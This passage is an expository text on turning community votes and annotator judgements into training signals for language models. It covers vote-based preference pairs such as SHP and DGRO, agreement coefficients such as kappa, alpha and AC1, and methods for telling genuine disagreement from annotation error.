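Suppose the ten annotators in the support forum example voted according to their binary labels. Reply A would get six upvotes and four downvotes, for a score of 3. A reply that only two people noticed, and both upvoted, would also score 3. We could tell the disputed reply from the obscure one by the number of votes, but not by the score alone.

Votes also come disproportionately from a small group of people. In the Reddit data used for *Cura* (2023), a system that predicts votes to help curate a feed, the most active 10% of users cast 86% of the votes. The data covers only users who had made their voting history public, so the figure may not hold for everyone. Still, a score can reflect the taste of a few heavy voters rather than the typical member's.

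Lambert and colleagues built a tool that highlights promising posts for moderators, using a separate model for each subreddit to predict whether a contribution would be well received. They report AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen desirable item above a randomly chosen undesirable one. The average was 0.75 for posts but only 0.60 for comments, where random guessing would give 0.5. Accuracy on comments was 73.6%, but a model that called every comment undesirable would be right about 67% of the time, because there were twice as many undesirable comments as desirable ones.

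Five moderators then used the tool to choose contributions worth rewarding. Of the 13 posts they picked, the model had marked four as undesirable or highly undesirable. Those two categories cover the bottom 40% of predictions, so random picks would have included about five. Thirteen posts are too few to be conclusive, but they give little evidence that predicted votes match what moderators value. One moderator suggested that this is because good content often takes longer to read, while most voters reward what they can take in quickly. Lambert and colleagues now regret the category names and suggest wording such as "likely to be well received".

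### Turning votes on two replies into a pair

Votes can also produce comparisons. *WorldPM* (2025) builds pairs from Reddit, Quora and StackExchange by taking two replies to the same post and preferring the one with the higher score. This can favor earlier replies, because they have longer to collect votes.

Stanford Human Preferences (SHP), a dataset by Kawin Ethayarajh and three colleagues, accounts for the extra exposure earlier replies can get by including a pair only when the higher-scored reply was posted later. Suppose reply A appears in the support forum at nine in the morning and reply B at noon. If A ends up with a score of 20 and B with 35, SHP labels B as preferred, because it overtook A despite being posted later. If B gets only 12, SHP leaves the pair out, since A may be ahead only because more people saw it.

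The dataset has 385,000 such pairs from 18 subreddits where people ask questions, such as r/askculinary and r/legaladvice. The post must have a score of at least 10 and each reply at least 2, and neither reply can come from a moderator or from the person who asked.

Because of the minimum score, even the losing reply has more upvotes than downvotes. The pairs therefore compare replies that voters liked to some degree, and give almost no information about what a community would reject. SHP's creators say the labels are meant to show which reply is more helpful, and advise against using them to reduce harm. SHP can help rank replies under a community standard, but it can't help determine which replies are acceptable.

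Under the timing rule, the preferred reply is always the later one, so wording that reveals a late arrival, such as "as others have said", could help a model predict which reply was preferred. The rule also doesn't correct for herding, in which people vote up a comment because its score is already high. The creators warn that votes cast independently, without seeing the score, might differ.

They also found that close results make poor training data. When they trained only on pairs where the winner had at least twice the loser's score, and used no more than five pairs from each post, the model became more accurate on r/askculinary, including on close pairs. They made both changes at once, so it isn't clear how much each helped. Dropping close pairs also risks dropping the replies that members disagree about. *VPO* (2024) instead uses both scores to set a target probability for the preference,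 so a narrow win need not count as much as a large one.

Votes do not always match what people prefer when asked directly. *GuessTheKarma* (2018) describes a game in which players chose between two images from Reddit. Scores predicted their choices well only when the difference in score was very large. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) reanalyses the game's data and finds that people preferred the higher-scoring image only about 58% of the time. Knowing which image had more net votes was less informative than asking three people, even though most images had received hundreds or thousands of votes. Part of the mismatch could be a difference in taste, since players may not have belonged to the subreddit the images came from.

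### Learning from what a community usually accepts

Some communities lack usable votes, and asking their members for labels may do harm. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, worked with support forums for people with eating disorders, where judging a series of replies could distress members. Their method, DGRO, requires only replies that a community has already accepted, meaning those that survived moderation and drew upvotes, likes or further replies. They assume that a reply resembling many accepted replies to similar posts is probably good.

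DGRO starts by converting every post and every accepted reply into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings are close together. For a new post, it finds the most similar earlier posts (150 in the main tests) and collects the replies to them. It then measures how densely those replies cluster around each candidate reply. If x is the candidate's embedding and x₁ to x_k are those of the collected replies, the density is proportional to

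(1/k) Σ exp(−‖x − xⱼ‖² / 2σ²)

where ‖x − xⱼ‖ is the distance between two embeddings and σ controls how quickly the influence of a distant reply fades. With σ = 1 and just three collected replies, at distances 0.5, 1 and 2, the average is 0.54. A candidate at distances 2, 2 and 3 gets 0.09.

The next step is to make artificial pairs in which the candidate reply with higher density is preferred and the other is rejected. DPO then trains the language model on these pairs as if people had compared the replies.

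Gerard and Volkova tested whether density predicts preferences, using SHP pairs from seven subreddits. Its accuracy in predicting which reply voters preferred ranged from 0.57 in r/askculinary to 0.72 in r/askhistorians. A supervised model trained on vote-based preferences scored 0.65 to 0.80. Density's accuracy fell to between 0.49 and 0.68 when they measured it against a random sample of replies from the whole subreddit instead of replies to similar posts.

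This tests whether typical replies get more votes, which is slightly different from the claim behind the method. The pool included both winning and losing replies, and SHP has hardly any replies that the community rejected. The results therefore don't show that density can separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

Accuracy also rose with agreement, which Gerard and Volkova measured by how far the winner's score exceeded the loser's. Across all seven subreddits, the rank correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.48, where 1 would mean accuracy always rose with agreement. Within single subreddits it ranged from 0.26 to 0.90 and was statistically significant in four. The signal is therefore weakest where members are divided. Models trained on votes are also more accurate on pairs with a wide score gap, but a developer using DGRO has no votes or labels to reveal the problem.

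The artificial pairs can also make a split look like a consensus. Suppose that 60% of the accepted replies in the support forum offer only sympathy and 40% add advice, and that the two kinds form separate, equally tight clusters. Density will be higher around the sympathy-only replies, so every pair that compares the two kinds will mark the reply with advice as rejected. The pairs would contain no evidence that four members in ten prefer advice.

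Gerard and Volkova then trained a small language model with DGRO for three eating disorder communities and a set of Russian-language forums about an armed conflict. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate the community's replies. Other language models judged the outputs, and on a sample of 200 examples their judgments matched the majority of three human experts 78% of the time.

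| Community | DGRO's win rate over the untuned model | DGRO's win rate over supervised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Eating disorders, Reddit | 75.4% | 53.8% |
| Eating disorders, forums | 72.2% | 57.6% |
| Eating disorders, Twitter | 76.1% | 56.9% |
| Conflict forums, VKontakte | 80.7% | 55.3% |

Judges clearly preferred DGRO to the untuned model, but its advantage over plain imitation was modest. Most of the improvement probably comes from training on the community's writing, and a little from the artificial pairs.

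Sometimes the pairs are meaningless. In one example, a post discussed buying the weight-loss drug semaglutide from compounding pharmacies. One candidate reply, supposedly from a pharmacist, asked whether there was a shortage, and the other defined the keto diet. Neither was a sensible answer, but the definition had the higher density, so it became the preferred reply. Gerard and Volkova advise against using DGRO across a whole platform, and say that small, polarised or fast-changing communities still need explicit human judgements.

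## Measuring agreement on labels and on comparisons

Moderation logs seldom record agreement, but a project that collects explicit judgements can have several annotators judge the same items and measure how often they agree. Low agreement can come from careless annotators, an unclear question or a real dispute among members, and an agreement coefficient alone is not enough to identify the cause.

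### Correcting for chance

The simplest measure is percent agreement, which is the share of pairs of annotators who gave an item the same label, averaged over all the items. If x of n annotators would keep a comment, the share of agreeing pairs is

[x(x − 1) + (n − x)(n − x − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

In the support forum example, six of the ten annotators accept reply A, so 21 of the 45 pairs of annotators agree, or 47%. A five–five split would give 44%, the lowest agreement possible with ten annotators.

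Some agreement is luck. Two people who each removed 5% of comments at random, about the rate on Reddit, would agree 90.5% of the time without reading anything. Agreement coefficients therefore compare the observed agreement, Pₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ:

(Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Like the Fleiss' kappa in the Facebook study, the result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for chance agreement, and negative when annotators agree less often than chance predicts. Researchers cannot observe Pₑ directly. Menzner and Leidner (2026) point out in *Multi-Label Agreement* that it follows from a model of how people would have labelled the items without the kind of agreement the researcher is looking for. The coefficients differ mainly in which model they use.

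In the table, p is the share of all labels that are "keep", p₁ and p₂ are the shares for two individual annotators, and M is the total number of labels.

| Measure | Chance term for binary labels | Assumption about chance | When to use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | None | Luck plays no part | Always, next to a coefficient |
| Cohen's kappa | Pₑ = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) | Each annotator labels at random, at their own rate | Two annotators who both label every item |
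| Fleiss' kappa | Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)² | All annotators label at random, at one shared rate | Two or more interchangeable annotators, with equal numbers of labels per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Dₑ = 2p(1 − p) × M/(M − 1) | Chance labels come from the pool of labels collected | Any number of annotators, with or without missing labels |
| Gwet's AC1 | Pₑ = 2p(1 − p) | Guessing is rare when one label dominates | A second opinion when one label is rare |

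Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. When no labels are missing, it differs from Fleiss' kappa only in that Dₑ is larger by a factor of M/(M − 1), where M is the total number of labels. For 200 labels, this factor is 1.005.

The chance term in AC1, Pₑ, shrinks as the labels become more lopsided, which looks odd. One way to understand this is to assume that a fraction 4p(1 − p) of the labels are guesses, and that guesses match half the time. If annotators keep half the comments, every label counts as a guess and Pₑ is 0.5. If they keep 95%, only 19% of the labels count as guesses and Pₑ is about 0.1.

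The choice between Cohen's and Fleiss' kappa matters when one annotator is stricter than the other. Suppose one annotator keeps 90 of 100 comments, and the other keeps 60 of those 90 and removes everything else. They agree on 70 comments. Cohen's kappa is 0.29, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.20. Fleiss' kappa is lower because it calculates chance agreement as if both annotators removed comments at their average rate, which gives a higher figure than using each annotator's own rate, as Cohen's kappa does.

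### The prevalence problem

Suppose two annotators label two sets of 100 comments. Each annotator keeps about half of the first set and nearly all of the second, and they disagree about 15 comments in each set.

| | Balanced set | Skewed set |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep | 45 | 80 |
| Both remove | 40 | 5 |
| Only the first annotator keeps | 8 | 8 |
| Only the second annotator keeps | 7 | 7 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 85% |
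| Cohen's kappa | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.70 | 0.32 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Agreement on removals | 84% | 40% |

In the skewed set, the annotators keep 88 and 87 comments, so the expected agreement for Cohen's kappa is 0.88 × 0.87 + 0.12 × 0.13, or about 0.78. The observed agreement of 0.85 is only 0.07 higher, out of a possible 0.22, so kappa is 0.31. The expected agreement for AC1 is only 0.22, so the same observed agreement gives an AC1 of 0.81.

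Percent agreement measures how often a second annotator would have given the same label, which is 85% of the time in both sets. Kappa and alpha measure how well the annotators agree about which comments to remove, beyond the agreement that their removal rates alone would produce. This agreement is high in the balanced set and low in the skewed one.

The last row of the table shows this more directly by giving the chance that, if we pick one of the two annotators' removals at random, the other annotator also removed that comment. In the skewed set, the two made 25 removals in total, but only 10 of these were for the five comments they both removed. A developer who wants a model to find comments that need removing should look at this figure and at kappa, because the 85% agreement mostly reflects comments that nobody would have removed.

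AC1 assumes that annotators hardly ever guess when one label dominates, and it can be badly misleading if that assumption is wrong. Two annotators who each kept 87.5% of comments at random, the average rate in the skewed set, would get an AC1 of 0.72, so 0.81 is less impressive than it seems. Menzner and Leidner found the same problem in simulations. When annotators labelled at random and one label made up 80% of the total, AC1 averaged 0.53, while a coefficient with Fleiss' chance term stayed close to zero.

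*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses social media comments to track harms from AI. Two annotators checked samples of a model's output and judged most of it correct. In some samples where one annotator had given every item the same label, kappa was 0.000, while AC1 and percent agreement stayed high. The study calls kappa deflated and treats the other two figures as evidence of strong reliability. The annotators agreed that most of the output was correct, but if one of them never marked an error, those samples contain no evidence that the two could agree on one.

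Statisticians still disagree about who is right. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (2023), Kilem Gwet, who devised AC1, objects that kappa computes chance agreement from all the labels, as though annotators had assigned every one at random. Helena Kraemer and colleagues reply that high reliability is hard to reach on any measure when the items are nearly all alike. Their reply seems stronger for community standards to the extent that the rare comments are the ones that matter.

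The best experimental evidence for Gwet's side comes from Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*. More than 300 people judged the lengths of bars on a screen. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could estimate how much agreement was due to chance, and they grouped the judgements into 384 sessions with different levels of difficulty and skew. Percent agreement predicted the true reliability best, with a squared correlation of 0.84, followed by AC1 with 0.72. For kappa and alpha, it was only 0.31. When 99% of the items belonged to one category, kappa averaged 0.04, although true reliability was 0.56.

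That result is serious for tasks with a right answer, but the experiment defined true reliability as the share of agreements not due to luck, counted equally for common and rare categories. A coefficient that falls as labels become more skewed was therefore bound to do badly. Whether a joke belongs in a forum also has no programmed right answer. Menzner and Leidner recommend choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, and reporting percent agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient alongside it.

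### Missing labels

Most projects don't get every annotator to label every comment. Krippendorff's alpha handles this by using every comment that has at least two labels and giving each label equal weight. Suppose four annotators label one comment and split three to one, three annotators all keep a second, and two both remove a third. Half of the pairs disagree on the first comment and none on the other two. Four of the nine labels belong to the first comment, so

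Dₒ = (4 × 0.5) / 9 = 0.22

With six "keep" labels and three "remove" labels, Dₑ is exactly 0.5, so alpha is 1 − 0.22/0.5, or 0.56. A fourth comment with a single label would not affect alpha.

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every item, so researchers using it have to discard incomplete items. Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, used simulations to compare it with Krippendorff's alpha. The two measures were practically identical with complete data. When half the labels were missing at random, Fleiss' kappa was 24% to 26% too low, while the error in alpha stayed below 1%.

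In real data, though, missing labels are seldom random. If annotators skip the comments they find hardest, alpha will also be too high. A "can't decide" button would at least show which comments these are.

### Agreement on comparisons

With comparisons, the prevalence problem mostly disappears. Neither reply has a fixed role like "acceptable" or "unacceptable", so a researcher can decide at random which one to call the first. Annotators who choose by luck will then pick the first reply half the time, and two of them will agree half the time. With Pₑ at 0.5, the coefficient is simply

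2Pₒ − 1

Fleiss' kappa and AC1 both reduce to this formula when p is one half. The shuffling matters because many datasets list the preferred reply first. Without it, the first reply would win every comparison in those datasets, and the coefficients would be meaningless.

Each annotator should also see the replies in a separately shuffled order. If two people see the same order and each picks the reply on the left 70% of the time regardless of content, they will agree 58% of the time. Shuffling separately lowers their agreement to the chance level of 50%.

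The support forum example shows that labels and comparisons can give quite different agreement coefficients even when the same people judge the same replies. Fleiss' kappa for the labels is −0.07 in version 1 and 0.20 in version 2, where all ten annotators accept reply B. The coefficient for the comparisons is 0.29 in both versions. All ten annotators prefer B to C, and they split six to four on the other two pairs, so an average of 64% of annotator pairs agree on each comparison. Three replies are far too few for a reliable estimate.

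Ties lower the agreement expected by chance. If annotators call a fraction t of pairs equal and divide the rest evenly, two of them will give the same answer by luck with probability

t² + (1 − t)²/2

Bansal and colleagues' annotators called 30.9% of pairs equal, which makes the agreement expected by chance 0.33. An agreement rate of 62% would then give a coefficient of 0.43, compared with 0.24 if there were no ties.

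The rule for scoring ties matters just as much. Bansal and colleagues gave half credit when only one side said "equal". If majorities declare ties as often as individuals do, this raises chance agreement to ½ + t²/2, or 0.55, where t is the share of ties. Their 62.7% match between one annotator and the majority of three others therefore gives a chance-corrected coefficient of about 0.18. Dropping the ties would bring chance agreement back to one half, but it would also remove the closest pairs, so the result would probably overstate agreement across all pairs.

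Published rates can be hard to compare for this reason. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), a test for models that judge answers about images, three experts said whether each of two answers was correct and then which was better, with ties allowed. After the researchers told them to focus on major errors and omissions, unanimous agreement on correctness rose from 61% to 75%, and what the researchers call "non-disagreement" on the comparisons rose from 63% to 75%.

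The two 75% figures may not represent the same level of agreement, because the rates expected by chance may differ. Three people answering yes or no at random would be unanimous 25% of the time. If non-disagreement means that no two experts picked opposite winners, three people choosing at random among the two answers and a tie would reach it 56% of the time.

### Labels and comparisons in BeaverTails

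*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports agreement rates for both labels and comparisons in one large dataset. The dataset contains questions designed to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot, along with the answers. Crowdworkers checked each answer against 14 categories of harm, such as violence and privacy violations, and labelled it safe only if it was free of risk in all of them. They then ranked the answers to each question twice, once by helpfulness and once by harmlessness. The larger release has 333,963 safety labels, 361,903 helpfulness comparisons and the same number of harmlessness comparisons.

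Ji and colleagues report only raw agreement. The coefficients below are rough estimates based on their published rates and on two assumptions, that each rate is the share of annotator pairs that agreed and that the comparisons had no ties. For the safety label, 44.64% of labels were "safe" and 55.36% "unsafe", so the agreement expected by chance, Pₑ, is 0.4464² + 0.5536², or 0.506.

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Chance agreement | Coefficient |
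|---|---|---|---|
| Is this answer safe? | 81.68% | 50.6% | 0.63 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | 62.39% | 50% | 0.25 |
| Which answer is less harmful? | 60.91% | 50% | 0.22 |

The annotators were answering different questions, so the difference in agreement doesn't show that binary labels are the more reliable format. The safety label is a prescriptive judgement based on 14 written definitions, while helpfulness depends more on taste. Even the harmlessness ranking requires annotators to judge the degree of harm, which the label doesn't.

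The comparisons may also have been harder to judge than the labels. For the first release, Ji and colleagues generated several answers to each question with the same small language model, Alpaca-7B, so many pairs were probably close in quality. Two annotators may easily agree that both answers in a pair are unsafe and still differ over which is worse. The answers they labelled, by contrast, range from polite refusals to instructions for a crime.

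The harmlessness comparisons also depended on the labels. Annotators saw each answer's safety label while ranking, and had to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one. This should have made agreement almost automatic on mixed pairs, those with one safe and one unsafe answer. If a fifth of the pairs were mixed and everyone followed the rule, the overall agreement rate of 60.91% would imply only about 51% agreement on the rest, barely above chance. The share of mixed pairs could be smaller, but the overall rate probably overstates how well annotators could distinguish two answers with the same label.

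*Cross-replication Reliability* (Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo, 2021) does not show the same gap. It gives typical coefficients of 0.2 to 0.4 for judging the toxicity of online discussions and 0.3 to 0.5 for tests of user satisfaction or preference. These figures also come from different tasks, so they don't show that comparisons are better, but they give reason to doubt that the BeaverTails gap holds for the two formats in general.

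### Confidence intervals

A coefficient from 100 comments is only an estimate. For the two sets of comments above, a standard large-sample formula gives 95% confidence intervals for Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.56 to 0.84 in the balanced set and 0.05 to 0.58 in the skewed set. The second interval is wider because only 20 comments in that set were removed by at least one annotator. Estimating kappa precisely for a rare kind of violation requires more examples of that violation, and adding a thousand harmless comments would help much less.

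The bootstrap is usually a safer way to get an interval. The researcher draws 100 comments at random from the original 100, with replacement, keeps all the labels on each one, and recalculates the coefficient. After 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. In simulations by Zapf and colleagues, intervals built this way contained the true value about as often as they should, especially with 200 items and at least five annotators. The usual formula for Fleiss' kappa did much worse, as did the bootstrap that Krippendorff proposed for alpha, which resamples pairs of labels instead of whole items. In a test with 100 items, the 95% intervals from Krippendorff's bootstrap typically contained the true value about 60% of the time.

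For comparisons, the researcher should resample prompts and keep all the comparisons for each prompt together. An annotator who prefers A to B and B to C will usually prefer A to C, so the three comparisons from one ranking are not independent evidence. To generalise beyond the annotators they hired, the researcher should resample annotators as well.

BeaverTails has so many judgements that sampling error is tiny and the intervals are narrow, but its figures are still in doubt because of how people made the judgements.

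### How reliable is an average?

Developers often train on the average of several labels, which for binary labels is the approval share. Cohen's kappa and the other coefficients describe how well individual annotators agree, and the average of several is more reliable than any one of them. If r is the reliability of a single judgement, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judgements:

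kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, checked this on a well-known dataset of word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity. The reliability of a single rating was 0.59, and that of the average of all 13 was 0.95. They also collected two new sets of 13 ratings for every word pair, and the agreement between the two sets' averages was 0.94.

With binary labels, kappa can serve as a rough value for r. At a kappa of 0.31, as in the skewed set, a project would need nine annotators per comment to raise the reliability of the approval share to 0.80. It would need 12 at 0.25, the figure for helpfulness in BeaverTails, and three at 0.63. The formula assumes that annotators are interchangeable, so it doesn't apply to a project that adds outsiders to a panel of members.

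A community's average judgment can be measured reliably even when its members disagree. For example, if 60% of a large community approves of a reply, large enough samples will consistently give an approval share close to 60%, but two members chosen at random will agree only 52% of the time.

A reliable average also does not guarantee a reliable majority vote. For that reply, two separate panels of three would reach the same verdict 54% of the time, and two panels of 13 only 65% of the time. Wong and Paritosh know of no ready formula for the reliability of majority votes, and suggest measuring it by repeating the annotation or by resampling. They recommend reporting the reliability of single judgements, which describes the labelling process, as well as that of the aggregate, which describes the data a model will learn from.

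### "Fair", "moderate" and "substantial"

Many studies describe agreement coefficients in words, using a scale that Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Agreement is "slight" up to 0.20, "fair" up to 0.40, "moderate" up to 0.60, "substantial" up to 0.80 and "almost perfect" above that. Journals and reviewers often expect at least 0.6. Landis and Koch thought the scale would be a useful guide but acknowledged that its divisions were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes.

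The same set of labels can be described as showing different levels of agreement, depending on the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, a study of psychiatric diagnoses, one pair of raters got a kappa of 0.565 ("moderate") and an AC1 of 0.757 ("substantial") for schizoid personality disorder. Switching from kappa to AC1 would move the skewed set of comments from "fair" to "almost perfect". *Liberal-Conservative Hierarchies of Intercoder Reliability Estimators* (2024) points out that some authorities use stricter limits of 0.67 and 0.80, so a reader could accept a kappa of 0.81 as almost perfect and then hesitate over an alpha of 0.79.

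A fixed kappa cut-off is particularly unsuitable for a disputed standard. A project that discarded every question with a kappa below 0.6 would keep the questions about spam and lose the ones that members argue about. It could also raise kappa without improving any judgements, by adding obvious violations until the two labels were balanced.

Comparing the figure with something concrete is more informative. Beckler, Thumser and colleagues (2018), in *Reliability in evaluator-based tests*, simulated 4,900 evaluators with known amounts of error to find what a given level of agreement meant for a particular task. For a model that judges text, an obvious comparison is the agreement between people. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, tested an automated judge that scored chatbot conversations on two qualities. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts a disagreement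 between 1 and 4 on a four-point scale as worse than one between 1 and 2. The judge agreed with human labels at 0.63 and 0.66 in a held-out test, while people agreed with each other at 0.60 and 0.61. Compared with the agreement between people, 0.63 is about as good as anyone could expect.

Wong and colleagues suggest having a second group label the same items and comparing agreement between the groups with agreement within them. They calculate a version of Cohen's kappa, κₓ, from pairs that contain one annotator from each group, and divide it by the reliabilities of the two groups:

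κₓ / √(reliability of group 1 × reliability of group 2)

Suppose forum members agree with each other at 0.40, outsiders with each other at 0.50, and members with outsiders at 0.30. The result is 0.67. It behaves like a correlation between the two groups' average labels, corrected for noise within each group. A result of 1 would mean that the groups rank the comments in the same order, however much individuals differ. One group could still be stricter throughout, so the project should also compare the groups' approval rates.

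## Telling dispute from error

Annotators who guess and annotators with firm but opposite views can produce the same agreement coefficient. A developer needs to know which has happened, because guessing calls for better annotation, while opposite views are part of what the model should learn.

### What alpha leaves out

In version 1 of the support forum example, every reply splits the annotators six to four. For each reply, 24 of the 45 pairs of annotators disagree, so the observed disagreement is 0.533. Of the 30 labels, 14 are "desirable" and 16 "undesirable", which makes the disagreement expected by chance

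2 × (14/30) × (16/30) × (30/29) = 0.515

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − 0.533/0.515, or about −0.04, which is roughly what random labels would give. In version 2, all ten annotators accept reply B. The observed disagreement falls to 0.356 and the expected disagreement to 0.460, so alpha rises to 0.23, even though the two camps still disagree just as much about A and C.

Within each camp, everyone gives identical answers:

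| | Labels, version 1 | Labels, version 2 | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for all ten annotators | −0.04 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Coefficient within each camp | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Agreement between members of different camps | 0% | 33% | 33% |

Alpha doesn't reveal the camps because it depends only on how many people approved each reply. If A still got six approvals and B and C four each, but from people chosen at random for each reply, there would be no camps and alpha would still be −0.04.

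The comparisons also show that both camps prefer B to C, so they agree that advice is better with sympathy. The version 1 labels don't show this agreement.

### Asking the same people again

A person with a settled view should give the same answer when asked again a few weeks later, while someone who guessed may not. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this check especially for subjective tasks, where we expect people to disagree with each other but not with themselves. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) found that only 56 of the more than 80,000 papers in a language processing archive reported it.

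They also had 16 crowdworkers label 200 items twice, two weeks apart. The items came from four tasks, and earlier annotators had disagreed about every item. The workers repeated their own answer 74% of the time. When judging whether a post was offensive, the task closest to moderation, they matched their own earlier label 74.4% of the time and another person's label 68.3% of the time.

Those two figures allow a rough estimate of how much disagreement was settled. Let a be the rate at which people agree with themselves and b the rate at which they agree with others. Two people with the same settled view should agree at rate a, and two people with opposite views at rate 1 − a. The share of pairs with opposite settled views is then

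(a − b) / (2a − 1)

For the offensive posts, the estimate is 0.061/0.488, or about one pair in eight. The raw labels disagreed in nearly one pair in three, so more than half of the disagreement may have been inconsistency. The estimate assumes that people are equally likely to make a mistake on every item, which is probably false. It will also overstate dispute if people remember their first answers.

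Abercrombie and colleagues suggest reading agreement between annotators together with each annotator's own consistency. When annotators are consistent but disagree with each other, they probably hold different views. When they are also inconsistent, the items may be ambiguous or the annotation poor. To test this, two researchers sorted the items into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their categories had no significant relation to the agreement rates. The two researchers agreed little with each other (kappa ranged from 0.02 to 0.47, depending on the task), so I would not count this as strong evidence against the idea.

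An annotator can be inconsistent without being careless. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, reports on an expert who divided three Sumerian myths into episodes and gave each episode one of seven labels, then repeated the task twice over the following months. The expert had invented the labels, yet kappa between the expert's own runs was 0.17 to 0.29. In two of the myths, the expert often moved a label one step earlier or later in the story between runs. This was only one reader, but annotators could shift in the same way between neighbouring categories such as "rude" and "hostile". Language models repeated their labels more consistently, at 0.50 to 0.85, so very stable answers from a paid annotator may have come from a chatbot.

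Annotators can agree more when they label the same items a second time. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), two annotators scored a set of texts again, and the correlation between their new scores was 0.678. This was higher than the correlation between either annotator's new and first scores, which suggests that the first round contained a lot of error. Some of the increase in agreement was to be expected, though, because the set included texts with unusually large initial disagreements.

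Letting annotators choose more than one label when they are unsure is a cheaper check. *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) did this for questions about whether one sentence follows from another, and people still chose a single label 83% of the time. Most of the variation was therefore between people who each gave a clear answer. This check can't replace repeat labelling, because someone who gives a clear answer today may give a different one next month.

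### Scoring a classifier against stable labels

Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, use repeat labels to work out how well a classifier matches people's settled views. They define a person's primary label as the one that person would give most often if they judged the same item many times without remembering earlier answers. If someone departs from their primary label with probability p, two of their answers will differ with probability r = 2p(1 − p). Solving for p gives

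p = (1 − √(1 − 2r)) / 2

The researchers applied this to the Jigsaw dataset, which has toxicity labels for 1.8 million comments, including 100,696 repeat labels. On comments where the labels split about six to four, annotators contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, so p is about 0.18.

Random slips pull every split towards fifty–fifty, so removing them makes the split more lopsided. If q is the observed share of one label, the estimated share of people who have it as their primary label is

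(q − p) / (1 − 2p)

An observed six-to-four split becomes an estimated split of about 65 to 35. If people had contradicted themselves 48% of the time, p would have been 0.4 and the estimated minority would have been zero.

Gordon and colleagues then scored classifiers against samples of these primary labels. One popular model's AUC fell from 0.973 against majority labels to 0.726. Even a hypothetical classifier that always gave the majority's answer scored 0.734. Against the raw individual labels, with no correction for slips, it scored 0.697. Correcting for slips thus removed only a small part of the shortfall, which suggests that much of the disagreement about toxicity is stable.

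The method probably still counts some noise as dispute. In 2,662 cases, one person had labelled the same comment at least three times, so the researchers could treat that person's most common answer as their true view. The correction moved accuracy only 27% of the way towards the value calculated from those answers, and AUC 36% of the way.

An AUC of 0.73 is also the limit for a classifier that gives one verdict for everyone in that pool of annotators. The limit for a single community could be higher or lower. Gordon and colleagues point out that a pilot of around 1,000 items can be enough to estimate the limit, so a developer can do this before paying for a full dataset.

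### Agreement within and between groups

If the developer knows something about the annotators, such as how long they have belonged to the forum, the next step is to check whether annotators who share that trait agree more with each other than with everyone else. *GRASP* (Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues, 2023) divides agreement within a group by the group's agreement with outsiders. A ratio of 1 means membership makes no difference, and a higher ratio means members share a view that outsiders don't.

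The ratio can fail on the sharpest disputes. In version 1 of the example, alpha within each camp is 1.00 and the cross-group coefficient from the previous section is −0.80, so the ratio is −1.25. A value below 1 is supposed to mean that people agree more with outsiders than with their own group, but here the opposite is true. Reporting the two figures separately is safer.

To test whether a pattern could be due to chance, Prabhakaran and colleagues shuffle the group memberships among the annotators many times and count how often the shuffled groups show a pattern at least as strong. Suppose the four who want advice all joined the forum this year, and the other six joined earlier. There are 210 ways to choose four people out of ten, and only one picks these four, so a random shuffle would match the labels to the joining dates this well about 0.5% of the time.

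That calculation holds only if the developer planned in advance to look at joining dates. Someone who tests 20 unrelated attributes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore report results with and without a correction for the number of tests.

Sometimes the group that differs is a single annotator. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from an AC1 of 0.62 to 0.22 when a new annotator joined. Pairwise comparisons traced the drop to the newcomer, who had labelled 66.7% of the items as stigmatising, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the two who had stayed on. They don't show why the newcomer differed, which could have been because of a misunderstanding of the task or a lower threshold for stigma.

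Obvious groupings of annotators, such as experts and crowdworkers, may not explain much of their disagreement. *PerspectiveMod* (Vecchi, Falk and colleagues, 2025) collected 12 labels for each of 225 comments from a civic discussion site and r/ChangeMyView, a debating subreddit. Five moderation experts and a larger number of crowdworkers judged whether a moderator should step in, either to enforce civility or to improve the discussion. Fleiss' kappa was 0.055 and alpha was 0.040, barely above chance, and agreement was low even among the experts.

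Part of the difference was strictness. The experts flagged fewer than 30% of comments, while some crowdworkers flagged up to 90%. Crowdworkers also rated each comment on qualities such as respect and misinformation, and these ratings explained 38% of the variation in their decisions. But the same person supplied the ratings and the decision, so this mainly shows that each person's judgements of a comment were consistent with each other.

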